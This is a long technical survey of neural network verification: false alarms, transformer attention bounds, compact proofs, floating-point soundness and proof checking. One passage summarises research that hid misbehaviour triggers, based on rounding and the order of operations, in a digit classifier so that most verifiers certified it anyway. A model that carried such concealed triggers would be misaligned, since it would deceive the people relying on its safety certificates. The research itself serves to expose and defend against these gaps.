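Most networks in use were not trained to make proofs easier. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on three ordinary classifiers of handwritten digits, with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons. They sampled 1,000 images and report results for 840 to 993 of them, depending on the network. They used perturbation radii of 0.03 and 0.05 on pixel values from 0 to 1, or about 8 and 13 of the 255 steps between black and white.

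The percentages below are calculated from their counts. "Proved" corresponds to certified accuracy and "not broken" to accuracy under attack, both as shares of the images with a result. The last two columns are again upper limits.

| Layers | Radius | Proved | Not broken | Gap (points) | False share of alarms | Missed share of robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 29.6% | 30.0% | 0.4 | 0.6% | 1% |
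| 2 | 0.05 | 9.7% | 11.3% | 1.6 | 2% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 55.9% | 63.3% | 7.3 | 17% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 17.3% | 36.9% | 19.7 | 24% | 53% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 47.9% | 62.7% | 14.9 | 29% | 24% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 12.1% | 39.6% | 27.5 | 31% | 69% |

The gap grows with depth and radius, as expected if errors build up from layer to layer and a larger region makes more neurons unstable. With two layers, the verifier settled almost every case. With six layers and a radius of 0.05, it proved 102 images robust, found counterexamples for 507 and left 231 open, so the network could be robust on anywhere from 12% to 40% of these images. This uncertainty arises in a network of only 1,536 neurons, far fewer than most networks in practical use.

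König tested a wider range of networks at the smaller radius of 0.012, about three steps of pixel brightness. The 79 networks came from earlier research, and many were trained either normally or to resist attacks. The table below covers the ReLU networks without pooling layers. An instance counts as solved if at least one of three GPU-based verifiers solved it.

| Images | Instances | Proved | Violated | Unresolved | False share of alarms, at most | Missed share of true properties, at most |
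|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2,500 | 2,180 | 128 | 192 (8%) | 60% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2,500 | 102 | 2,262 | 136 (5%) | 6% | 57% |

The unresolved shares are similar, but the other two rates are almost reversed. Most of the digit properties hold, so few of the alarms are real faults and the false share may be high. The false share stays low for the photographs, however weak the verifier is, because most of those properties fail. A low false alarm rate can therefore mean only that the network is not robust.

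The number of false alarms also depends on the verifier. Of the 2,308 digit instances that at least one of the three verifiers solved, all three solved only 948, so a user with a single tool may get many more alarms than the table suggests. Verifiers differed more on digit networks with sigmoid activations. On 600 instances, two verifiers that run on graphics processors proved 272 properties between them, while two that run on ordinary processors proved 544. If those proofs are correct, at least 272 of the first pair's 328 alarms, or 83%, were false. The counts don't separate loose bounds from timeouts and software failures, but the user gets an alarm in each case.

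### Real counterexamples that people excuse

A perfect verifier would still raise some alarms that people consider false. Afzal and colleagues show an image of a 0 that α,β-CROWN changed slightly until the network labelled it 6. The changed image looks like a 6, so a person would accept either label. The alarm is still true by the definition used so far, because the label changed and the property doesn't allow that. The mistake is in the property, which requires a single label across a region that contains images of more than one digit.

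To count such cases, the researchers used nine other digit classifiers in place of human judges. They accepted a label if at least three of the nine chose it, and excused a counterexample if the tested network gave it an accepted label. For photographs, they used 13 classifiers and required four to agree. Their headline rates are 6.9% of counterexamples for digits and 1.95% for photographs, but each comes from a single combination of network and radius. Across all the combinations they tested, the rates are 5.7% for digits and 3.4% for photographs.

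They then checked one digit network by hand, the two-layer one at radius 0.03. Of the 48 counterexamples that the classifiers had excused, 13 were real errors, leaving 35 that were excusable. Of the 647 that the classifiers had not excused, they would have excused 44. The total is 79 excusable counterexamples out of 695, or 11.4%, although the paper reports 12.86%. The same check on a photograph network gave 5.7%. For the digit network, excusable counterexamples are a much bigger problem than failed proofs, which left only four images unresolved.

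Changing the property can remove these alarms, though a more precise abstract domain cannot. The researchers let the network return any label that the nine classifiers accepted for the original image, so the verifier searched only for other labels. On the same network, the share of excusable counterexamples fell to 3.2%, and the number of proofs rose from 294 to 307. But the guarantee now depends on the nine classifiers. If they split between 4 and 9 on an image that a person clearly sees as a 9, the verifier will not report a change to 4. This risk is real, since the classifiers excused 13 real errors.

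### Comparison with the limits in software

Google disables an analyser when complaints exceed 10%, and Coverity's developers saw problems when more than 30% of alarms were false. By those standards, the best network verifier, α,β-CROWN, does fairly well. At most 10% of its alarms were false in the 2025 competition and at most 15% in 2026. The upper bound ranged from under 1% to 31% on the ordinary digit networks and was 71% on CIFAR-100. The basic verifier's false alarm rate on ACAS Xu was 64%, an exact figure rather than an upper bound.

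These percentages include counterexamples, which need no further work, so they make the reviewer's job look easier than it is. On ACAS Xu, 90% of SuperSimple's unresolved cases were safe, and a programmer whose warnings were false that often would soon stop reading them.

The software limits also come from companies that wanted to find bugs and didn't need a proof. They don't limit the share of safe operations that a tool fails to prove safe, which matters more to someone who has to demonstrate safety. On the six-layer digit network at radius 0.05, at most 31% of the alarms are false, which is close to Coverity's limit, but the verifier may have failed to prove robustness for 69% of the robust images.

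## What changes when the network is a language model?

Language models are far larger than the digit network on which the verifier may have missed 69% of the robust images, which has only 1,536 neurons. They also depend on attention, which multiplies uncertain values by one another, and they have no obvious property to verify. Solving one of these problems would not solve the other two.

Network size affects verification difficulty less than one might expect. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN had more trouble with two small vision transformers, which use attention, than with a far larger image classifier, though some of the classifier's properties were easier.

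### How attention multiplies uncertainty

A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called its embedding. Attention heads then let each token collect information from other tokens. From the token it is updating, a head computes a query q. From each token j that it reads, it computes a key k_j and a value v_j. The score of token j is

s_j = (q · k_j) / √d,

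where d is the length of the query. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_n)),

and the head outputs the weighted average a₁v₁ + … + a_n v_n.

A layer of a ReLU network multiplies uncertain quantities only by fixed weights. The attention layers of a transformer also multiply uncertain quantities by each other, first queries by keys to compute scores, and then the resulting attention weights by the values being averaged. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first robustness verifier for transformers. The verifier encloses each of these products between two planes.

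Suppose q and k are single numbers between −1 and 1. The plane q − k + 1 is an upper bound on the product qk. It is exact where q = −1 or k = 1, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, while the product is −1. The mirror-image plane k − q + 1 is exact at that corner but gives 3 at the opposite corner, q = −1 and k = 1. The smaller of the two planes at each point is also a valid bound and is tighter than either alone, but it consists of two flat pieces, and the number of pieces would grow exponentially from layer to layer.

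Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, avoid this by expressing the fold as a ReLU. The smaller of two numbers A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B), so a verifier can choose a single plane with the methods it already has for ReLUs. In tests on 1,400 properties of ten models, this was more precise than Shi's planes for most properties, but it took more time. Even the best upper plane has a large error. It must be at least 1 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so it is also at least 1 at their midpoint, where the true product is 0. A head with d = 64 that compares 20 tokens with one another computes 400 scores, each the sum of 64 such products.

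Verifiers also lose precision when they bound softmax. Bonaert and colleagues introduced a zonotope verifier for transformers in 2021. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes it as limiting the number of noise terms and using the fact that the attention weights add up to 1. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derived tighter curved bounds on softmax and proved more properties of small digit classifiers with attention.

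*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this part of the problem exactly. The verifier has only an interval for each score and must find the lowest possible average of some fixed numbers, weighted by the softmax of the scores. The minimum occurs with every score at one end of its interval. The tokens with the smallest numbers get their highest scores and the rest get their lowest, so once the tokens are sorted by their numbers, only the dividing point is unknown. With 49 tokens, there are 50 cases to check instead of 2⁴⁹.

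On small classifiers that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s using attention over 16 image patches, CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images at a radius of 0.03. With the exact softmax step it certified 77.8%, so at least 72% of the original alarms were false. On all ten digits, the rates were only 3.3% and 12.9%, even at the smaller radius of 0.02. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can do better using only the score intervals. Any further gain requires using how the scores depend on each other and on the values.

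### Certifying a single head

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that attention is hard to verify because of the product of query and key. The problem is to find the largest value that one head's output can take along a chosen direction when its input tokens vary within given sets. The direction might measure, for example, how much the head directly favours one next word over another.

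If the query is fixed, the exact worst case is easy to compute. Let h_j be the reading of token j's value. The head's reading exceeds a level λ exactly when the sum of e^(s_j)(h_j − λ) over all tokens is positive. Because the query is fixed, each term depends on only one token, so a solver can maximise the terms separately and adjust λ until the largest possible sum is zero. That λ is the worst case, and finding it takes a median of 0.13 seconds for a head of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

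If the query varies as well, every score depends on it and the terms no longer separate. Ataei proves that the problem is then NP-hard even for two tokens in boxes. The proof reduces max-cut to this problem. Max-cut is the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The proof encodes the edges in the head's weights and the division in the corners of the boxes, so finding the highest reading also finds the best division.

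Approximation does not help in general. When the score between the two tokens can vary by 1.12 to 2, no fast algorithm can bound every such head to within 0.5% of its output range, unless P = NP. Every fast verifier must therefore raise false alarms on some heads when the limit the user wants to prove lies between the true worst case and the verifier's bound.

Ataei's own method treats each product of uncertain quantities as a new variable and requires the matrix of all these products to be positive semidefinite. Every set of real products satisfies this condition, and imposing it keeps the new variables consistent with one another. For the exponential in the softmax, the method uses an exact lower bound and a chord as the upper bound. Over an interval of width w, the chord exceeds the curve by at most about w²/8 times the curve's height, so halving the width cuts this error to a quarter.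 By comparison, halving a range centred on zero only halves the error of the ReLU triangle. Ataei proves that the error of the whole bound shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, and gives an example in which it shrinks no faster.

The experiments covered all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts, with each token's vector free to move within a ball. The table gives the median error for heads attending to five tokens, as a percentage of the output's true range.

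| Radius, as a share of the vector's length | Query | CROWN | CROWN with adjusted slopes | Conic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Fixed | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 1% | Fixed | 11.3% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | Varies | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | Varies | 64% | 53% | 4.8% |
| 1% | Varies | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic method was more precise than CROWN, a linear bound propagation method, on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. CROWN's error also shrank roughly with the square of the radius in these tests, but no theorem bounds that error. CROWN is much faster, taking 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head, while the conic method takes a median of 22 seconds when the query varies.

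### A weak certificate or a fragile model

Earlier attention verifiers give no limit on how loose their bounds are. Ataei points out that a weak certificate therefore "cannot be told apart from a fragile model". Suppose an engineer wants a reading to stay below 10 and the verifier returns an upper bound of 12. Some input may push the reading above 10, in which case the model needs to change, or the reading may never exceed 9, in which case only the verifier needs to improve. For the image classifiers in the previous section, only a successful attack or a better verifier could settle the question.

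A limit on the verifier's error can also show that an alarm is true. Ataei's theorem gives a number G, which can be computed before solving the main problem, such that the true worst case is at least the bound minus G. If G is 1.5 in the example, some input produces a reading of at least 10.5, so the alarm is true even though nobody has found that input. If G is 3, the case remains unresolved. In the GPT-2 tests with a varying query, the actual error had a median of 21% of G and a maximum of 56%. With a fixed query, the maximum was 78%. G overestimated the error in all these tests, so it would leave some true alarms unresolved.

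This verifier can confirm alarms as well as raise them, which is an unusual advantage. So far it applies to one attention head at a time, and a large change in one head does not necessarily change the model's answer, because other heads may compensate.

### From one head to a whole model

To bound a whole model, a verifier must carry the errors from each operation into the next, and Ataei explains why linear bounds handle this badly. Layer normalisation, which runs before each attention layer, computes the variance of a token's 768 numbers. If the token can move by at most ρ in total, one number can change by ρ only if the others stay fixed. A verifier that treats each number separately lets all 768 change by ρ at once, so it overestimates the quadratic part of the variance by a factor of 767.

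The curved part of a block is what remains after the best straight-line approximation. For this part of selected GPT-2 blocks, the theory predicted that separate treatment would overestimate by a median factor of 140, and CROWN's actual error followed the predictions closely. This factor is for a single block, and GPT-2 small has 12 blocks.

The conic method avoids this loss within a head, but its running time rises steeply with the length of the text. The median time grew roughly cubically, from 22 seconds for five tokens to 115 for nine and 382 for thirteen. At that rate, verifying one head on 1,000 tokens would take more than five years. Ataei describes a sparser version whose size would grow only in proportion to the length of the text, but has not measured how much precision it loses.

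The largest language model with a published sound bound from input to output appears to be TinyBERT, which Liu and colleagues verified as a classifier of positive and negative reviews. The property to be proved is that the label stays the same when the embeddings of selected words move within a small ball. TinyBERT is a compressed version of Google's BERT, with about 14 million or 67 million parameters in its standard versions. The largest models with public weights have around a trillion parameters, at least 15,000 times as many, and they write long answers instead of choosing one of two labels.

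*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with larger models, including TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters in 22 blocks. It makes an explicit copy of each block and records how far the copy's output differs from the original's on a set of prompts. Anyone can rerun the comparison to check the record. A block passes if, among other things, the difference is negligible for at least 94% of the tokens. On ten test prompts with 251 tokens in total, a model assembled from the copies predicted the text almost exactly as well as the original.

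This agreement is unsurprising, because Andric copied the weights unchanged and the differences come only from the numerical details of the two implementations. The certificates cover only the tested prompts. Andric does not claim "a formal guarantee for all possible inputs of a real LLM", and describes the certificates as empirical summaries. A BlockCert certificate is therefore a reproducible test record and does not meet the definition of soundness.

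The paper contains a computer-checked proof of a bound on the total error. If block i's copy is wrong by at most ε_i on every input, and block j can magnify a difference by at most L_j, the total error is at most the sum of the ε_i, each multiplied by the L_j of every later block. Andric knows the ε_i only for the tested prompts, and the magnification limits for the five blocks examined lie between 160,000 and 600,000. When Andric altered block 15, the change grew about tenfold by the end of the model. If each of the six later blocks had a limit of 160,000, the theorem would guarantee only that the change grew by a factor of at most about 10³¹.

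### What to prove about text

Astrée's developers knew which properties to prove because the C standard defines what counts as an error. For an image classifier, the property can be that the label stays the same. But the properties people care about in a language model, such as never helping someone build a weapon, have no agreed mathematical form.

Verifiers of language classifiers have mostly used the ball from image verification. As Liu and colleagues argue, a certified ball around a word rules out any synonym attack within it, but the ball may contain no synonyms. In Ataei's tests, the largest radius was 5% of the word vector's length and most were 2% or less. A vector within 1% of the original must point within 0.6 degrees of it, which is unlikely for a different word. Almost no point in such a ball corresponds to a word, so a counterexample there may be an input that nobody could type.

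A larger ball may include words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", because words used in similar contexts often have similar embeddings. A review classifier should change its label when one replaces the other, so a property that forbids the change is wrong. No ball of this kind covers inserting, deleting or reordering words. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that limits based on distances between embeddings do not match how text works and become very loose over many layers.

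Lists of allowed substitutions are closer to what a user means. If each of 20 words has ten permitted alternatives, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences. Ataei shows that the exact worst case for one attention head is still easy to find. The solver fixes the query word to each of its ten candidates in turn and treats the other words separately as before, which takes only about 2,000 scores. But this works only while the words vary independently, and after the first layer each token's vector depends on many words.

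Another approach is to fix the prompt and bound the probability of certain outputs. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a tool that builds a tree of possible continuations. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 90%, or it reaches a maximum number of tokens. A model checker then computes the exact probability that a text in the tree has some measurable feature, such as a biased choice of words.

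The discarded branches matter more as the text gets longer. If the tool keeps exactly 90% of the probability at each of ten steps, the finished tree covers only 35% of the total. Suppose biased texts inside the tree account for 2% of the total probability. The true figure could then be anything from 2% to 67%, because the tool never examined the other 65%. These bounds are sound, but they apply only to one prompt and ten tokens of output.

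Nobody can test a language model on every prompt, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose replacing the model with a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that assigns each text a number, such as its probability, because algorithms for checking automata have existed for decades. Their construction handles a one-layer transformer and fills a table with the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending. Even if both have at most two tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 would require about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The automaton also only approximates the model, and the test comparing the two is statistical, so a proof about the automaton is not guaranteed to hold for the model.

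Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, note that verifying transformers is undecidable in general. They work instead with C-RASP, a small programming language that can express much of what transformers learn. One program recognises correctly nested brackets by counting opening and closing brackets, and rejects a text if the closing brackets ever outnumber the opening ones. They translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, whose existing model checkers can verify them. Learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds on each benchmark. However, their method learns programs from examples of accepted and rejected texts, without looking inside any trained transformer, so showing that a particular transformer behaves like the program would require a separate proof.

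### Shorter proofs from understanding a mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a trained network's weights to try to work out which steps it carries out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether this knowledge makes proofs shorter in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The theorem to prove is a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all inputs, whereas a robustness theorem for an image classifier covers only inputs close to one image.

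The obvious way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length.

In these models, the attention head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so in the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, the single 50 still gets slightly more than half of the attention.

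The first shortcut uses the fact that a head outputs a weighted average. Suppose the sequence is 50, 12, 31, 7. If the model is right whenever the largest number is 50, the last is 7, and the other places hold only 12s or only 31s, then it is also right on the original sequence. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, and it can assume the worst-case order. This cuts the number of arithmetic operations by a factor of about four million and still proves an accuracy of 95.3%.

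Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by bounding parts of the model separately and assuming the worst case for each. When two parts depend on the same number, this loses the relation between them, as interval arithmetic does with x − x. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the terms that depend mainly on the shared number from one part into the other before bounding each. This raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

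| Proof | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Proved accuracy, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Parts bounded separately, shared terms combined | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a simplified attention matrix | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with the direct path from input to output also simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |
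| Parts bounded separately, shared terms not combined | 2 million | 34.9% |

The simplified attention matrix keeps only one pattern, that larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. The simplification saves no operations in a model this small, but it would make the number of operations grow more slowly as models get larger. Among models with proofs of the same length, those whose attention came closer to the single pattern, and was therefore explained more accurately by it, generally had tighter bounds.

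Even the 95.3% proof leaves 4.7% of sequences unproved, although the models get only 0.08% wrong. If every unproved sequence counts as an alarm, about 98% of the alarms are false.

Tracking errors more carefully may not prevent the loss of precision, because a trained model contains small irregularities that the explanation leaves out. In practice they mostly cancel, but a proof that cannot show this must assume that they all add up in the same direction. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such irregularities do not build up.

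*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of interpretability research, because a good explanation should make a proof tight and short. Later work extended the method to networks that do modular addition and other group operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a more detailed explanation of group operations gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

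In those studies, people had to write a new proof for every task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes how to generate a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a model's internal values at many layers as combinations of a few features. The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. As in BlockCert, each layer multiplies the error from the previous one, and the bound for the whole model was vacuous, although the bound within a single layer of ordinary neurons was not.

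Much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on a neuron. Training the crosscoder to concentrate the effect raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in its description, and to 80% with a 20% increase in the description's error. This training leaves the language model unchanged, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that training networks for verification can cause.

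### Whether interpretability could replace specialised domains

Astrée's developers removed false alarms by finding which fact the analyser had lost and adding a domain to express it. Intervals, for example, cannot express that a filter's state stays inside an ellipse. A mechanism found by interpretability could serve the same purpose for a language model. For example, a general verifier doesn't search the weights for the fact that attention grows with the size of the number.

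The comparison holds in two respects. First, a wrong explanation cannot make a compact proof unsound, because the computed accuracy limit is valid for any weights and a poor explanation only makes it looser. The directives that Airbus's engineers added to their code were safe for the same reason. Second, the proof methods worked on all 151 models, although each began training from different random weights, much as one repair helped in many places across Airbus's family of programs.

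But the ellipse holds exactly, apart from a small allowance for rounding, while a mechanism in a trained network holds only approximately. The proof has to account for everything the explanation leaves out, and these remainders add up over the layers. Airbus's engineers could continue until no alarms were left, but the compact proofs lost most of their precision on a one-layer model whose task can be described in one sentence.

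Interpretability may be useful sooner for narrower questions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a kind of zonotope to prove that an observation about attention on one input, such as which tokens receive the most weight, also holds for all nearby inputs. This certifies part of an explanation without bounding the model's final output.

Writing the proofs may soon stop being the main difficulty, since language models already write sound rules for new activation functions. A proof would still need an argument that the unexplained remainders stay small when combined, and a proof about a chatbot would also need a property to prove. For max-of-four, that property came from the exact definition of a correct answer, and for Airbus it came from the C standard.

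## What is lost when a verifier's guarantee is weakened?

Sound verification does not yet scale to a whole language model, so a weaker guarantee that does may look attractive. Many users already have a weaker guarantee than they think, because a verifier that is sound in theory can certify an unsafe network as safe if the network runs in rounded arithmetic or the verifier has a bug. These users put up with false alarms without getting the soundness they expected in return. Other tools are designed to show only that a property holds with high probability.

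### A proof about a different network

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it can represent only even whole numbers. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0. In the 64-bit format the answer is 1. If a neuron computes this expression and the property requires a result of at least 0.5, a verifier that uses 64-bit arithmetic proves the property even though the 32-bit network violates it.

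The order of the additions matters too. If a program using 32-bit floating-point numbers adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it, it gets 512. If it starts from 2²⁴, adds the ones and then subtracts 2²⁴, it gets 0, because rounding removes each 1 as it is added. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds the exact real-number output, while a practically sound one bounds every output the deployed network can produce. The paper proves that an interval computed with careful rounding always contains the exact sum but can miss the result of adding the numbers in another order. In the example, a 32-bit interval calculation that starts with the ones gives exactly 512 and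 misses the 0. One that starts with 2²⁴ gives a range from 0 to 1,024, which covers both results. A verifier could in principle search for the order that gives the lowest result, but Szász and colleagues suspect that this search is NP-hard.

They then built such sums into a classifier of handwritten digits, as triggers for hidden misbehaviour. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another classified 0.11% correctly when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten. The researchers tested ten verifier configurations, including several from the CROWN family, on 100 images. All ten caught the easiest order trigger but missed the precision trigger and the hardest order trigger. Missing the hardest order trigger matters less in practice, because that trigger never fired in any of the eight environments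 tested.

An attacker has to design these triggers. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output very slightly, which matters only for inputs close to a decision boundary. But a company that downloads a network from a stranger cannot assume it is ordinary. Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier, but they point out that bound propagation would be sound if the deployed network always used the same order of operations, precision and rounding, and the verifier matched them exactly.

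### Verifying the code instead

Astrée avoids part of this problem because it allows for rounding and analyses C code, which spells out the operations. Engineers could do the same for a network by writing it in C and running a software verifier on it. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested how well this works.

One of their examples is SoftSign, the activation function x / (|x| + 1). For real numbers it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers doubles at 16, so when the program adds 1 to the second input, it rounds the result up. This makes the denominator slightly too large and the quotient too small.

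The researchers assembled 912 such problems with known answers, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and ran eight leading software verifiers on them. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems and an incorrect one on 3%, so about one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and supplying explicit code for functions such as tanh made little difference. For now, an engineer has to choose between a network verifier that ignores the deployed arithmetic and a software verifier that models it but rarely reaches an answer.

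### False proofs that nobody can contradict

Verifiers are large programs with bugs that can produce false proofs, which are hard to notice when no other tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou, successor to Reluplex, reported proofs for every property in the vision transformer (ViT) benchmark, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Something similar may have happened again in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full marks because nobody found a counterexample, but this is weak evidence that its proofs were valid, since the benchmark was chosen to exclude breakable images. ACT may have made a real advance, but that would be surprising because, on non-transformer networks for CIFAR-100 photographs, it proved only 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127.

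Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, made false proofs detectable by planting counterexamples in advance. For each of a set of random data points, they picked another point near the edge of the allowed region and gave it a wrong label. They then trained a network to give the wrong label at the planted point, by only a small margin, and the right label at every input an attack could find elsewhere in the region. To stop the network from forgetting earlier attacks, they kept training it on those from the last 300 rounds.

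The researchers then ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample the attacks found. In 26 small networks, 206 counterexamples remained. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, although the allowed regions had radii of 0.5 and 0.2.

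Three verifiers claimed proofs for properties that were false:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all ten false properties of two networks with average pooling, a step that replaces small windows of values by their averages. When they split on inputs instead of neurons, they still "proved" seven and four.
- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 false properties on a tanh network and two vision transformers.

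PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, but neither could handle the transformers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made errors because both used the same library for computing bounds, which assumed that pooling windows always lie edge to edge and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did not. Agreement between two tools is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The library's developers fixed the bug once they had the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected its link to an outside solver but did not find the exact cause.

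### How many competition results were wrong

In the 2025 competition, the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because of rounding. They therefore scored the results twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on the organisers' machine, and the second allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Kaulen and colleagues report these numbers of incorrect results, including missing counterexamples, for the regular track:

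| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The counts are higher in the second column because the looser rule accepts more counterexamples, and these contradict more proofs. Every property in the competition's version of SoundnessBench was false, yet NeuralSAT and CORA earned points for 30 false proofs under the strict rule. All 30 counted as errors under the looser rule.

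A tolerance can turn a true property into a false one by loosening a constraint. As a compromise, the organisers' 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, and its output is recomputed in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot be used against another tool's proof, so two contradictory answers can both score.

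SobolBox accounts for most of the errors in the table, and it is unsound by design. It runs the network on well-spread sample inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs for worse ones, and reports a proof if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, 382 of the 795 proofs accepted under zero tolerance became errors under the looser rule. On ACAS Xu, the same tool had 118 accepted proofs and one error. The error rate was therefore about half on one benchmark and under 1% on the other, and the user had no way to tell which rate applied.

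### Proofs that a second program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample, and a tool can make its proofs checkable too by recording the steps. Take the absolute-value network from the first section, with output y and input x between −1 and 1, and the property that y is at most 1.5. For x at least 0, a violation would have to satisfy

x ≤ 1, y − x ≤ 0 and −y ≤ −1.5.

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so this case contains no violation. The case with x at most 0 works the same way. In general, the verifier records a nonnegative weight for each inequality, chosen so that the weighted sum cancels the variables and leaves a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such weights exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. A checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the recorded cases cover all possibilities.

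*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* introduced proof checking for the Marabou verifier in 2022. If a rounding error has led Marabou to a false proof, the check fails and the user gets a warning, which is a safer mistake than accepting the false proof.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking one case is fast, taking time proportional to the size of the data, even with exact fractions. But a complete proof has to cover every case that the splitting creates, so it is often extremely large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed facts that the verifier had learned but the proof did not need. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and checking 30% to 88% faster, but added 7% to 20% to the verification time.

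The checker must also be reliable. Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that itself used floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a replacement whose correctness the researchers could prove, written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an earlier version of the Imandra checker that let users save time by accepting parts of a proof unchecked, which made the result less certain.

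The larger limitation is coverage, because a checker for one kind of evidence may be useless for another. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) distinguishes four kinds that verifiers produce. *TorchLean* (2026) describes work to rebuild neural network verification inside the proof assistant Lean, but its developers had not yet reimplemented all of α,β-CROWN. Another option is to prove the verifier correct once and for all. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this close to infeasible for a mature tool, though *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) reports success for one component of the verifier VeRAPAk. The competition's organisers want to eventually require checkable proofs.

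A perfectly checked proof can still describe a different network from the one deployed. If the checker uses exact fractions and the deployed network uses 32-bit numbers, the checker would not detect the triggers described by Szász and colleagues.

### Randomized smoothing

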